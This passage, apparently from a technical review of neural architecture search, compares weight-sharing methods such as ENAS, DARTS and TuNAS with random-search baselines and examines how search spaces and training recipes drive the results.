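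Yu and colleagues conclude that all three methods perform similarly to random sampling, but their own tests on images show statistically significant advantages of 0.35 points for ENAS and 0.42 for NAO. These are small in absolute terms, although NAO's architectures made about an eighth fewer errors than random ones. DARTS was 0.18 points ahead, which could easily be chance. Even a random architecture in this space is good, which leaves little room for any search to show an advantage.

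Liu and colleagues ran four DARTS searches and kept the best, which helps a method with variable results, so judging DARTS by its average may be unfair. Yu and colleagues reproduced the published Penn Treebank result with the random seed that Liu and colleagues had released, but the ten seeds that followed gave the much weaker average in the table. However, selecting the best search would not obviously have put DARTS ahead of random sampling, because the best recurrent cell in the whole experiment came from a random draw.

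The results for random cells also cast doubt on ENAS's original control, in which Pham and colleagues' one random cell scored 81.2 on the test set. Random cells here averaged around 60, with little variation. Bad luck alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the cells or their training probably differed too.

### Measuring the misranking

Yu and colleagues tested whether the space was too easy by running the methods on spaces where they knew how good each architecture was. In the space of 32 recurrent cells they had trained individually, none of the three methods ever found the best cell. DARTS never found any of the top five. ENAS picked the same cell in all ten runs, and that cell was slightly worse than average.

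They then tested the shared weights directly, training them by giving each batch to an architecture drawn uniformly at random. This removes any bias from a controller that favours some paths. They ranked the architectures by their scores with the shared weights and compared this with the ranking from separate training. Over ten repetitions in the recurrent space, Kendall's tau averaged −0.004, and the highest value was only 0.282. On average, the shared weights put about half the pairs in the right order, which is no better than chance.

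Tau was higher for image cells from NAS-Bench-101 but fell as the cells grew:

| Nodes in the cell | Architectures in the space | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91 | 0.441 | 72% |
| 5 | 2,500 | 0.314 | 66% |
| 6 | 64,000 | 0.214 | 61% |
| 7 | 423,000 | 0.195 | 60% |

A search can tolerate inaccurate scores if it re-evaluates the top candidates later. Successive halving does this at every rung, but ENAS retrains only one finalist and DARTS compares only four. With so few checks, an error in the shared-weight scores usually leads to the wrong final choice.

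In the most informative experiment, Yu and colleagues reran the same search strategies, ENAS's controller and NAO, on the seven-node space, but replaced the shared-weight scores with each candidate's accuracy from the NAS-Bench-101 table, where every architecture had been trained separately. The last column below gives the chance that the best result of ten searches beats the best of ten random draws. If the best search result ranks *r*th among the 423,624 architectures, the chance is (1 − *r*/423,624)¹⁰.

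| Method | Scores from | Mean accuracy | Best rank in ten runs | Chance of beating ten random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | Shared weights | 92.21% | 57,079 | 24% |
| NAO | Shared weights | 92.59% | 19,552 | 62% |
| ENAS | Shared weights | 91.83% | 96,939 | 7% |
| NAO | Separate training | 93.08% | 3,543 | 92% |
| ENAS | Separate training | 93.54% | 4,610 | 90% |

With accurate scores, ENAS went from much worse than chance to much better than chance. Its controller could therefore learn, and its earlier failure came from the misleading scores that the shared weights produced. NAO's 62% with shared weights was partly luck, because it always chose an architecture from its initial random pool.

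The experiment does not show that either strategy beats random *search*. ENAS's best rank of 4,610 is in the top 1.1% of the space, and a random search of about 90 candidates would reach that rank on average if its scores were equally accurate. The experiment also does not offer a practical alternative, because it relied on a finished table of accuracies. In a new search space, a program would have to train each candidate separately to get those accuracies, which is what weight sharing was meant to avoid.

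### A shared network that did rank well

Bender, Kindermans and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Simplifying One-Shot Architecture Search*, had reached a much more favourable conclusion. They trained a large shared network, which they called a one-shot model, without a controller or adjustable blends. They then drew about 20,000 architectures at random and scored each by switching off the parts of the network it did not use. Scoring each architecture took around 15 seconds on one GPU, so the whole set took about 80 GPU-hours.

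Switching off most of a trained network can ruin its predictions, because its parts learn to depend on one another. Bender and colleagues prepared the network for this with path dropout, which randomly disables connections during training. If an operation has *k* inputs, each one drops out with probability *r*<sup>1/*k*</sup>, which keeps the chance of losing all of them at *r*. With *r* = 0.05, each input drops out with probability 22% if there are two inputs and 65% if there are seven.

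The scores depended heavily on the amount of dropout. With too little, most architectures scored terribly because the network had never been trained with so many of its parts removed. Too much dropout bunched the scores together between 66% and 78%, and the network no longer concentrated on its most useful operations. For the final search, Bender and colleagues started with almost no dropout and increased it steadily.

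To check the scores, they divided the 20,000 architectures into groups by one-shot accuracy, drew four from each group and trained each one separately five times, for about 28 epochs each time. They describe the relationship between the two accuracies as "near-monotonic", meaning that architectures with higher one-shot accuracy almost always had higher accuracy when trained separately. One-shot accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%, while accuracy after separate training ranged only from 92.0% to 94.5%. They attribute the wider range to the shared network coming to rely on the most useful operations, so that an architecture without them does far worse than it would if it could train its own weights.

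Choosing architectures by these scores also produced smaller and more accurate networks than choosing at random. Bender and colleagues looked for the smallest architectures whose one-shot accuracy was in roughly the top tenth. At one of the widths they tested, ten of these averaged 95.6% accuracy after full training, with 1.3 million parameters, while ten random architectures averaged 95.0% with 1.7 million.

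### Why the two studies disagree

Yu and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, Bender and colleagues used path dropout, which trains the shared network quite differently from sampling a single path at a time. Their tests support this explanation, since the correlation they found depended on getting the dropout right. Second, they trained only a small sample of architectures separately, whereas smaller spaces can be checked completely. Yu and colleagues did check all 32 recurrent cells, but for image cells they also used a sample, of up to 200 architectures.

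The way Bender and colleagues drew their sample probably matters more than its size. They took four architectures from every group, which gives the very bad ones as much weight as the good ones, and an architecture that scores 30% is easy to rank against one that scores 90%. A plain random sample would contain more architectures with similar scores, so the correlation would be lower. The scores were much less informative among the better architectures. Those with one-shot accuracies between 80% and 85% averaged about 94.1% after separate training, and those at 90% or above averaged about 94.4%.

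Bender and colleagues' reference ranking was also an estimate, since they compared the shared-weight scores with accuracies after only 28 epochs of training, while the NAS-Bench-101 accuracies came from 108. Their paper plots the relationship without giving a correlation coefficient, so its strength can't be compared directly with Yu and colleagues' 0.195.

These findings are compatible. A carefully trained shared network can separate poor architectures from decent ones, which is enough to beat a random draw. There is only weak evidence that it can find the best of the decent ones. With the simpler training methods of ENAS and NAO, the network's ranking of architectures can be nearly useless.

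### How DARTS collapses

Besides misranking architectures, DARTS can fill a cell with skip connections, which have no weights to train. In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) ran DARTS on four simplified search spaces and three image data sets, and it selected bad cells in all 12 combinations. In three of the spaces, nearly every connection it selected was a skip connection. Those three spaces were subsets of the original DARTS search space and should have been easier to search.

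In the fourth space, each connection could use either a convolution or an operation that replaced its input with random noise. A search should never pick noise, but DARTS picked it for five of the eight operations in the CIFAR-10 cell that preserves image size.

The optimization kept lowering the blended network's validation error, but the architectures derived from that network got worse. In a space of 81 architectures, DARTS came close to the best one and then moved away from it after about 40 epochs. Random search that scored its candidates with shared weights performed roughly the same throughout and ended up ahead of DARTS.

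Zela and colleagues traced much of the damage to the final step, when DARTS turns the blend into a single architecture. At the end of the search, *α* sits near a minimum of the validation loss, and rounding moves it away by some amount *δ*. For a small move, the loss becomes approximately

$$L_{val}(\alpha + \delta) \approx L_{val}(\alpha) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T H\,\delta$$

where *H* is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its largest eigenvalue gives the curvature in the steepest direction. If the minimum is flat, rounding changes little, and if it is sharp, the same move can destroy the network's accuracy. Rounding is a large move, so the formula is only a rough guide, but the measurements agreed with it. When the curvature was low, rounding never caused a large drop in accuracy. Across 24 architectures in one of the spaces, the largest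 eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.867 with final test error.

### Proposed repairs

The curvature rises as the search goes wrong, so Zela and colleagues used it to decide when to stop. Their version of DARTS stops when the largest eigenvalue, averaged over neighbouring epochs, has grown by more than a third in five epochs, and returns the architecture from before the rise. The validation loss would not work for this purpose because it keeps improving even as the search goes wrong. The table gives average test errors on CIFAR-10 over three runs.

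| Choices on each connection | Standard DARTS | DARTS with the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Two preselected operations | 4.66% | 3.05% |
| Convolution or skip connection | 4.42% | 3.41% |
| Convolution, skip connection or nothing | 4.12% | 3.71% |
| Convolution or noise | 6.95% | 4.17% |

They also found that regularizing the weights more strongly during the search led to flatter minima and better architectures. Later methods constrain the blend of operations. *β-DARTS* (2022) penalizes the operations' softmax shares, and *Λ-DARTS* (2022) tries to align the preferences of different cells in the network.

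Another approach, used in *SGAS* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2019), is to fix one connection at a time during the search and delete its unused operations, so the shared network gradually becomes an ordinary one. Over ten searches, tau between accuracy during the search and accuracy after retraining was 0.56 with one rule for choosing the next connection and 0.42 with another. For DARTS, it was 0.16 in the first-order version and −0.29 in the second-order version. Unrelated rankings of ten architectures often produce a tau of 0.25 in either direction, so the negative figure for DARTS is no evidence that its ranking was reversed.

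*DSNAS* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2020) dropped the retraining. It samples one operation per connection and trains the weights and the architecture choices together until the network is ready to use. Because the network keeps these weights, the search does not need a score to predict how it would perform with new ones. The method reached 74.4% accuracy on ImageNet in 420 GPU-hours (17.5 GPU-days), including all the training. Hu and colleagues reported a 34% saving over methods that search and then retrain, far less than the thousandfold saving ENAS had claimed for the search alone.

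## Random search given the same budget

Random search learns nothing from its trials, yet it is hard to beat, because good candidates are often common enough to find by luck. If a fraction *q* of the search space is good enough, *n* random draws all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

A 95% chance takes about 3/*q* draws.

| Target | Share of the space | Draws for a 95% chance |
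|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| Top 1% | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Top 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| One of the dozen best in NAS-Bench-101 | about 1 in 50,000 | about 150,000 |

The formula accounts for a candidate's rank but not its quality. If everything in the top 5% is nearly as good as the best candidate, 59 draws will probably include one that is good enough, but if only one candidate in 50,000 is good enough, they will almost certainly fail to find it. The formula also assumes that the scores are reliable enough to identify the best draw.

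### Few settings matter

*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) gave another reason why random search does well compared with grid search, then a standard way to tune a network. Suppose a network has two settings and only one affects the result. A grid of nine trials, with three values of each setting, tests only three values of the one that matters, while nine random trials test nine.

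In "Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization" (2012), Bergstra and Bengio tuned small neural networks with seven hyperparameters on eight data sets of tiny images, most of them handwritten digits. Random searches of eight trials matched or beat grid searches that had averaged 100. A statistical model of the results suggested that only one to four of the seven hyperparameters mattered on any one data set. The learning rate always mattered, but the other important hyperparameters differed between data sets, so nobody could have known in advance which settings needed a fine grid.

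Random search needs more draws for each additional setting that matters, but no more for settings that don't. Suppose good values take up a tenth of the range of every important setting. With one such setting, 29 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one good candidate. The same chance takes 299 draws with two important settings and about 30,000 with four.

Bergstra and Bengio ran into this limit themselves when they used random search on deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network, with up to 32 hyperparameters. They compared it with experts who had combined manual tuning with small grids. Random search used 128 trials per data set, while the experts had averaged 41. Random search found a better network on one data set, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. The experts had chosen later trials in light of earlier ones, and this adaptive strategy did slightly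 better with about a third of the trials. The experts also carried their experience from one data set to the next, an advantage that the trial count doesn't include.

The 2026 survey *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* still describes random search as often matching or surpassing structured methods on a fixed budget, because few hyperparameters matter. That explains why random search beats grid search, but it gives no reason to expect random search to beat a method that can learn which settings matter and concentrate on them. Bergstra and Bengio themselves considered adaptive methods the most promising direction.

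### The baselines in earlier papers

The weight-sharing papers had compared their methods with very few random architectures. ENAS used one in each search space, and DARTS used 8 recurrent cells and 24 image architectures. The chance that at least one random draw lands in the top 5% of a search space is only 34% with 8 draws and 71% with 24.

*Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* used a similar control with a larger sample. It compared 20 architectures from a trained controller with 20 random ones. The controller's architectures scored reliably higher after both short and longer training, which shows that the controller had learned something. However, its training had used the scores of more than 2,000 architectures, so a fair comparison would have been with the best of 2,000 random architectures.

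Li and Talwalkar noticed a further weakness in even the thorough comparisons, such as Real and colleagues', which trained every random candidate without early stopping. They therefore built two stronger versions of random search and tested them in DARTS's search spaces.

The early-stopping version was ASHA, which trained candidates for between 1 and 300 epochs and advanced a quarter of them at each rung. Each candidate averaged 9 minutes of GPU time on Penn Treebank and 19 minutes on CIFAR-10, where training one in full took four hours.

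The other version used weight sharing without a controller or a blend of operations. It trained the shared weights on randomly drawn architectures, then used those weights to score thousands of random architectures and kept the best. Li and Talwalkar ran this search four times, as Liu and colleagues had done with DARTS, and retrained the four winners to choose one.

### Results on Penn Treebank

| Method | Test perplexity | GPU-days of search and selection |
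|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 random cells | 59.4 | 2 |
| ENAS, retrained with the DARTS recipe | 58.6 | Not known |
| DARTS, first-order | 57.6 | 1.5 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 2 |
| ENAS, published result | 56.3 | Not known |
| DARTS, second-order, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2 |
| DARTS, second-order, published result | 55.7 | 2 |
| Random search with weight sharing, two runs | 55.5 and 56.5 | 1.25 each |
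| Best hand-designed network in the comparison | 54.4 | None |

With about 2 GPU-days, random search with early stopping tried over 300 cells and reached a perplexity of 56.4. That closed about four-fifths of the gap between the earlier random baseline and DARTS. It also came within 0.1 of the published ENAS result listed by Li and Talwalkar, although Pham and colleagues' paper reports a slightly better 55.8.

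Random search with weight sharing reached 55.5, then the best result for an automated search on this benchmark. A second run with new random seeds did worse, at 56.5. The two runs average 56.0 and the two DARTS results average 55.8, but two results per method are far too few to say which is better. The hand-designed network beat all of them, mainly because it used an output layer that the searched networks did not.

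It is unclear why the weight-sharing version did so well here. Yu and colleagues found that shared weights ranked recurrent cells no better than chance, although in a much smaller space. If the ranking was equally poor here, scoring 2,000 cells was little better than picking one at random, and the search benefited mostly from retraining four finalists. That would mean decent cells are very common in this space.

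### Results on CIFAR-10

Li and Talwalkar trained each of their final image networks ten times, so the averages below do not depend on a lucky training run.

| Method | Average test error | Parameters (millions) | GPU-days of search and selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 24 random architectures | 3.29% | 3.2 | 4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 2.2 | 9 |
| DARTS, first-order | 3.00% | 3.3 | 2.5 |
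| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% | 4.3 | 9.7 |
| DARTS, second-order, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 3.3 | 10 |
| DARTS, second-order, published result | 2.76% | 3.3 | 5 |
| NASNet-A | 2.65% | 3.3 | 2,000 |
| AmoebaNet-B | 2.55% | 2.8 | 3,150 |

Random search with early stopping tried over 700 architectures and closed about half the gap between the earlier random baseline and DARTS. The paper's claim that it does at least as well as ENAS on both benchmarks is a little generous. On CIFAR-10, the claim compares the best of ten training runs, with 2.85% error, to ENAS's published 2.89%. The average of the ten runs was 3.03%. However, the network random search found had fewer than half as many parameters as the ENAS network.

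Random search with weight sharing did better, but its 2.85% test error was the best of six complete runs. The others ranged from 2.86% to 3.00%, and the average was 2.92%. If DARTS's 2.78% is typical, choosing architectures adaptively avoided about 14 errors on 10,000 test images compared with that average. But Li and Talwalkar ran their full DARTS procedure only once, so these results don't show how much its error varies.

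The weight-sharing version of random search is the better test of adaptive choice because it scores architectures with shared weights, as DARTS does. The early-stopping version differs from DARTS in both how it picks candidates and how it scores them. The small gap between random search with weight sharing and DARTS suggests that the controllers and gradients in the weight-sharing papers added little to what the shared network and the choice among four finalists provided.

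### Who tuned what

The weight-sharing version did worse at first. On CIFAR-10, with the settings that Liu and colleagues had used to train DARTS's shared network, the four architectures it selected averaged 3.45% error, compared with 2.94% for four DARTS trials. Li and Talwalkar then trained the shared network for longer, reduced the maximum size of its gradients, scored more architectures and enlarged the network. The fifth combination of settings they tried averaged 3.03%.

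On Penn Treebank they tried four combinations, and the best one trained the full-size network during the search. DARTS had to search with a smaller network because a blend of operations takes more memory than a single path.

The 9.7 GPU-days in the table cover only the final combination of settings. Li and Talwalkar used test error to choose among both the CIFAR-10 trials and the settings, which makes the 2.85% look slightly better than it should. The DARTS result also benefited from choosing among trials this way, but not from choosing among five settings.

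However, Li and Talwalkar point out that they started from DARTS's settings, which may have taken considerable tuning to find. They also trained their final networks with settings that the DARTS team had tuned for its own architecture. The early-stopping version's results are less impressive than the other version's but more convincing, because it ran with ASHA's default settings and extra tuning can't explain them.

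### None of twelve papers was exactly reproducible

Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers that had introduced new architecture-search methods at three leading conferences since 2018. Repeating a result exactly requires the code for the search, the code for the final training, a record of any tuning of the final network and the random seeds. Six papers came with both kinds of code, one with only the code for the final training and five with neither. None came with the seeds, so none was exactly reproducible.

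This is a strict standard, and Li and Talwalkar's own early-stopping search fails it too, because its choices depend on the order in which machines finish. Failing it doesn't make a paper wrong, since DARTS failed and yet repeating its search gave almost the published results on both benchmarks. A more serious problem is that ten of the twelve papers reported only the best architecture they had found, presumably from a single search. When results vary as much as they do for random search with weight sharing, a single search cannot show that one method is a tenth of a percentage point better than another.

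### How far the finding extends

Lindauer and Hutter wrote that this paper and a few others had led to "serious scepticism of outsiders" about architecture search. The finding is narrower than that reaction suggests. Random search came close to the leading weight-sharing methods in two search spaces, on two small data sets and with budgets of roughly 2 to 10 GPU-days, once it could score candidates with equally little compute.

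Search can still help. Both versions of random search scored hundreds or thousands of candidates, and on CIFAR-10 both clearly beat the best of 24. The finding is also consistent with Real and colleagues, whose evolutionary search beat random search when each had 20,000 candidates and the same training. *Random Search is a hard baseline to beat for Neural Architecture Search*, the title of a summary from Determined AI, where Talwalkar also worked, is a fair description of the result.

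### Larger search spaces

*Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gave the most detailed reply. Bender had led the 2018 work on one-shot models and Liu had led the work on DARTS, so both had a stake in the answer. The group argued that the negative results came mostly from small data sets and sometimes from heavily restricted search spaces, and might only show that the algorithms were difficult to implement and tune.

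Bender and colleagues' method, TuNAS, alternates between training shared weights and training a controller, as ENAS does. Its controller is simpler than ENAS's, with a separate set of probabilities for each design choice. The task was to find an accurate ImageNet network that ran on a phone in a fixed time, about 84 milliseconds in two of the search spaces and 57 in the third. For the random baseline, they drew random architectures until they had enough within a millisecond of the target, trained each from scratch for 90 epochs and kept the best. They ran TuNAS five times in each space. The table gives accuracy on validation images.

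| Search space | Architectures | Average random network | Best of 50 | Best of 250 | TuNAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | 10²¹ | 74.1% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| ProxylessNAS, enlarged | 10²⁸ | 72.1% | 74.6% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| MobileNetV3-like | 10⁴³ | 71.7% | 74.6% | 74.9% | 76.6% |

A TuNAS search took 8 to 13 hours on a 32-core TPU system, and training one random network took 1.7 hours. A random search of 50 networks therefore used roughly 7 to 11 times as much compute as a TuNAS search, and a random search of 250 used 33 to 53 times as much. Random search still did worse than TuNAS in all three spaces. Going from 50 networks to 250 improved its results by only 0.2 or 0.3 points, so a somewhat larger budget would not have closed the gap.

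On the test set, TuNAS beat the best of 50 random architectures by 1.0 point in the smallest search space, 2.1 in the middle one and 1.7 in the largest, so its lead did not consistently grow with the size of the space.

The enlarged space shows that random search had done better in the small one because the designers had already built good choices into it. In the original ProxylessNAS space, they had fixed the number of filters in each layer, using values close to those from an earlier search that used much more compute. The enlarged space let the search choose each layer's number of filters from seven options. The average random network got 2 points worse, while the networks from TuNAS stayed as good as before.

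### What TuNAS leaves open

Bender and colleagues compared a search that learned which architectures to choose and shared weights among them with one that chose architectures at random and trained each separately. They don't report results for random search with early stopping or with shared weights, the two versions that had done well against DARTS.

Early stopping would probably not have let random search beat TuNAS. With the compute used for one TuNAS search, random search could train only about 5 to 8 networks. On CIFAR-10, early stopping let Li and Talwalkar try about 13 times as many candidates as full training would have. The same increase here would allow 60 to 100 candidates, and TuNAS beat the best of 250 that were trained more fully. Leaving out random search with shared weights matters more, because that comparison could have shown how much of TuNAS's lead came from its controller.

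The result also depended on careful engineering. During the first quarter of each search, TuNAS trains the shared weights without the controller and often switches on more operations and filters than a single architecture would use, so that all the weights get some training. Without this warm-up, accuracy in the enlarged space fell from 76.4% to 75.8%, which was still one percentage point higher than the best of 250 random networks.

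Bender and colleagues typically needed seven searches to find a network that ran in the target time when they used the reward formula from earlier work. Seven searches take as much compute as training 33 to 54 random networks, so counting only the last search would have greatly understated the compute that learned search used. Their new formula, which penalizes any departure from the target time, removed the need for the extra searches.

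TuNAS also did little better than networks already known to be good. The reference networks in the three spaces scored 76.2%, 76.2% and 76.5% on the validation images, within 0.2 points of TuNAS. A search method can therefore beat random search by a wide margin in a difficult space and still only match the best existing design.

### More recent comparisons

Papers from 2026 follow Lindauer and Hutter's advice on fair comparisons to different degrees, and their results still depend on the search space.

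*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) held the search space, starting architecture, training recipe and evaluation method fixed and changed only the search strategy. Regularized evolution did best on three tasks and random search on the other three. The paper takes this as a sign that the space contains many strong candidates, which is consistent with the best-of-*n* formula. Two equally good strategies would also often split six tasks evenly by chance.

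Adaptive methods may still gain something when very few evaluations are allowed. *RAISE* (2026) tuned systems that look up documents before a language model answers a question. Each method had 20 evaluations, and 11 of the 12 non-random methods beat random choice by modest margins. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 12 were compared with the same random baseline over only three trials. If that baseline scored unusually low by chance, nearly every method would have beaten it.

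Giving every method the same compute does not always isolate the effect of the search strategy. *Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records* (2026) compared a new method, ATHENA, with random search, evolution and two other methods given the same total compute. ATHENA had the best average result in 10 of 12 combinations of hospital and task. But the competing methods had to pretrain and fine-tune every candidate separately, so some of ATHENA's advantage may have come from scoring each candidate with less compute, as with TuNAS.

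Random search does badly when most candidates are harmful. *AutoMem* (2026) searched for memory designs, which are systems that let a language-model agent store and retrieve information from earlier work. Without memory, the agent scored 65.0% on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. Most of ten randomly drawn designs lowered its score. The best raised it to 69.7%, but finding that design required testing all ten on the full benchmark. When the search instead scored the designs on a small batch of questions, the one it picked scored only 63.0% on the full benchmark, worse than having no memory.

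## The search space and the training recipe: what humans had already decided

Random search works well when good candidates are common, and designers have made them common in cell-based search spaces. A program that searches for a cell chooses only a small part of the finished network. People choose which operations the cell may contain, how many cells to stack, how wide to make them and how to train the result.

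### What a cell search leaves to the program

The table lists these decisions for the CIFAR-10 networks that DARTS builds. *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) is the source for most of the entries.

| Part of the network | Setting | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Connections inside a cell and the operation on each | Different in every search | Program |
| Operations on offer | Eight, including "no connection" | Designers |
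| Nodes in a cell | Four | Designers |
| Inputs to a cell | Outputs of the two cells before it | Designers |
| Number of cells | 8 during the search, 20 in the final network | Designers |
| Filters at the start | 16 during the search, 36 in the final network | Designers |
| Filters further in | Double after each reduction cell | Designers |
| Final training | 600 epochs with three regularization methods | Designers |

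The NASNet search space also restricts the wiring inside a cell. *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition* (Xie, Kirillov and colleagues, 2019) sets out the rules. Every cell reads from the two cells immediately before it, every node takes exactly two inputs, and an extra node joins all the outputs that no other node uses. Many graphs with five nodes break these rules, so no search strategy can find them in this space.

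The designers also improved the space from one paper to the next. If a cell has *k* nodes and *o* operations on offer, the program picks two earlier outputs and two operations for each node, which gives

$$o^{2k}\,\big((k+1)!\big)^2$$

possible cells, many of them duplicates. The NASNet space, with 13 operations and five nodes, has about 7 × 10¹⁶ by this count, while the DARTS space, with eight operations and four nodes, has about 2 × 10¹¹. One team in between, which built a search called PNAS, had dropped five operations that NASNet's search never selected. People were using the results of one search to narrow the space for the next.

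Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*, measured the effect of such changes. They trained about 1,000 random networks from each of five cell spaces on CIFAR-10 and adjusted for differences in size and computation. The two earliest spaces, those of NASNet and AmoebaNet, were noticeably worse than the rest, and the DARTS space was the best overall. A smaller replication on ImageNet gave similar results. The experiment used no search strategy, so some of the progress that papers credited to better strategies probably came from better spaces.

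### Eight methods against random sampling

Yang and colleagues wanted to measure search strategies without the help they get from the space and the recipe. They took eight methods, most of them relatives of DARTS, and ran each one eight times with different random seeds. They also drew eight random architectures from each method's own search space and trained them with that method's own recipe. They then calculated the relative improvement over random sampling:

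$$RI = 100 \times \frac{Acc_m - Acc_r}{Acc_r}$$

Here *Acc*<sub>m</sub> is the average test accuracy of the architectures the method found, and *Acc*<sub>r</sub> is the average for the random ones. A method scores zero if the two averages are equal.

Besides CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and three smaller collections of photographs, which cover eight sports (Sport8), 67 kinds of indoor scene (MIT67) and 102 species of flower (Flowers102).

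| Method | Average of the five | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Sport8 | MIT67 | Flowers102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGANET | 0.96 | −0.48 | 1.37 | 0.43 | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| PDARTS | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1.20 | 0.51 | 1.19 | 0.20 |
| StacNAS | 0.71 | 0.43 | 2.87 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.16 |
| MANAS | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.20 | 0.33 | 1.48 | 0.70 |
| DARTS | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| ENAS | −0.43 | 0.01 | −3.44 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
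| NAO | −0.66 | 0.44 | −0.01 | −2.05 | −1.53 | −0.13 |
| CNAS | −0.87 | 0.74 | −0.89 | −1.06 | −0.66 | −2.48 |

Thirteen of the 40 results on single data sets are negative, and the average of all 40 is 0.14%. Only PDARTS beat random sampling on every data set. CNAS had the largest gain on CIFAR-10 but did worse than random sampling on the other four. Yang and colleagues suspect that such reversals happen because researchers had tuned most of the methods' settings on CIFAR-10. None of the eight methods' papers reported how long that tuning took.

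These results are poor, since random sampling is a weak baseline. But the measure makes gains on easy data sets look smaller than they are. At 97% accuracy, an improvement of 0.32% is about 0.3 percentage points, which removes a tenth of the errors. Some of the larger values are also less reliable than they look. Sport8 has only about 316 test images, so a difference of 1% is about three images per network.

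### A space with almost no bad architectures

Yang and colleagues then trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space with DARTS's recipe. Their accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The published DARTS cell averaged 97.24%. If accuracies in this space follow a normal distribution, roughly one random architecture in five or six would do as well in a single training run.

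The choice of operations mattered little. Yang and colleagues replaced most of them with a deliberately poor set, including plain convolutions with filters as large as 11 × 11 pixels, which need far more weights than the operations DARTS normally uses. They trained 56 random architectures from this space, and accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. The extra weights may have offset some of the harm from worse operations, so the test did not fully isolate their effect. Changing the number of cells, which a person picks, had a much larger effect than choosing a different random architecture. Yang and colleagues conclude that the fixed overall structure explains most of the space's success.

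### When the spread is close to the noise

In another test, Yang and colleagues trained 32 random architectures twice, changing only the random seed. Accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.39 at most. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.48, so about a quarter of all pairs swapped order even with full training.

The same figures give a rough idea of how much a good search strategy could have gained. If the noise is normally distributed, an average change of 0.13 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.12 for a single run. Removing that noise from the total spread of 0.23 leaves about 0.20 for real differences between architectures. Identifying the best of ten random architectures without error would then gain 0.31 points over the average. Identifying the best of 1,000 would gain 0.65, so examining a hundred times as many candidates would add about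 a third of a percentage point.

An advantage that small is also very hard to detect. If the results of two methods vary as much as the random architectures did, comparing eight final networks from each has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it is at least about 0.3 points. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points with the same probability would take about 80 searches per method. A method that chooses architectures well would therefore usually look the same in this space as one that doesn't, so a finding that no method clearly beats random sampling is weak evidence about whether the methods can choose well.

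The noise also undermines one of Yang and colleagues' conclusions. They trained 32 architectures with two different numbers of cells and found a tau of 0.54 between the two rankings. They took this as evidence that rankings change with depth, which would harm methods that search with 8 cells and build with 20. But the rankings had changed slightly more when only the seed differed. Depth may still have an effect, but this experiment cannot distinguish it from variation between seeds.

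Other spaces leave more room for search to improve results. Radosavovic and colleagues took two networks from a space built around ResNet, one ranked at the top and one in the middle, and trained each 100 times. The gap between them was large compared with the variation from run to run, so that space did contain real differences for a search to find.

### What the training recipe adds

Yang and colleagues compared the effect of the recipe with that of the architecture by training eight random DARTS architectures with ten recipes. The plainest recipe was 600 epochs with no extras. The most elaborate was 1,500 epochs with cutout, path dropout, extra classifiers partway through the network, and AutoAugment, a set of image distortions. Accuracy differed by more than three points between these two recipes, while the largest gain from any of the eight search methods on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points.

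With the elaborate recipe, one of the eight random architectures reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the best published result at the time. That recipe also widened the networks from DARTS's usual 36 initial filters to 50, so some of the gain came from size rather than training. A hand-designed ResNet-50 responded similarly to the recipes.

Radosavovic and colleagues tested three networks under two training recipes. ResNeXt is a hand-designed relative of ResNet, and they tested the best version from their random draws after widening it.

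| Network | Published error | Their default recipe | DARTS's recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 6.61% | 5.91% | 3.65% |
| ResNeXt | None | 4.90% | 2.75% |
| DARTS | 2.83% | 5.21% | 2.63% |

DARTS leads ResNet-110 by 3.8 points in the published figures, but by only 1.0 when both are trained with the same recipe. Under that recipe, DARTS leads ResNeXt by 0.12 points and needs about 40% more computation. With the default recipe ResNeXt is ahead, so even the ranking of the architectures depends on how they are trained.

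### Randomly wired networks

If designers had built so much into the cell space, the obvious experiment was to build a different space and see whether random networks did well there too. Xie and colleagues gave up the cell and took their wiring from classical random graphs:

- In the Erdős–Rényi model, each pair of nodes has the same fixed chance of a connection.
- In the Barabási–Albert model, nodes arrive one at a time and tend to connect to those that already have many connections.
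- In the Watts–Strogatz model, nodes sit in a ring and connect to their nearest neighbours, and then some connections move to random nodes.

To turn a graph into a network, a program numbers the 32 nodes and points every connection from the lower number to the higher, so that data cannot travel in a loop. Each node adds up its inputs using learned weights, applies a convolution and sends the result along every outgoing connection. The whole network consists of several such graphs in sequence, with more filters and a smaller image at each stage. Nearly all the computation happens in the nodes, and every network has the same number of nodes, so a graph with more connections uses about the same amount of computation.

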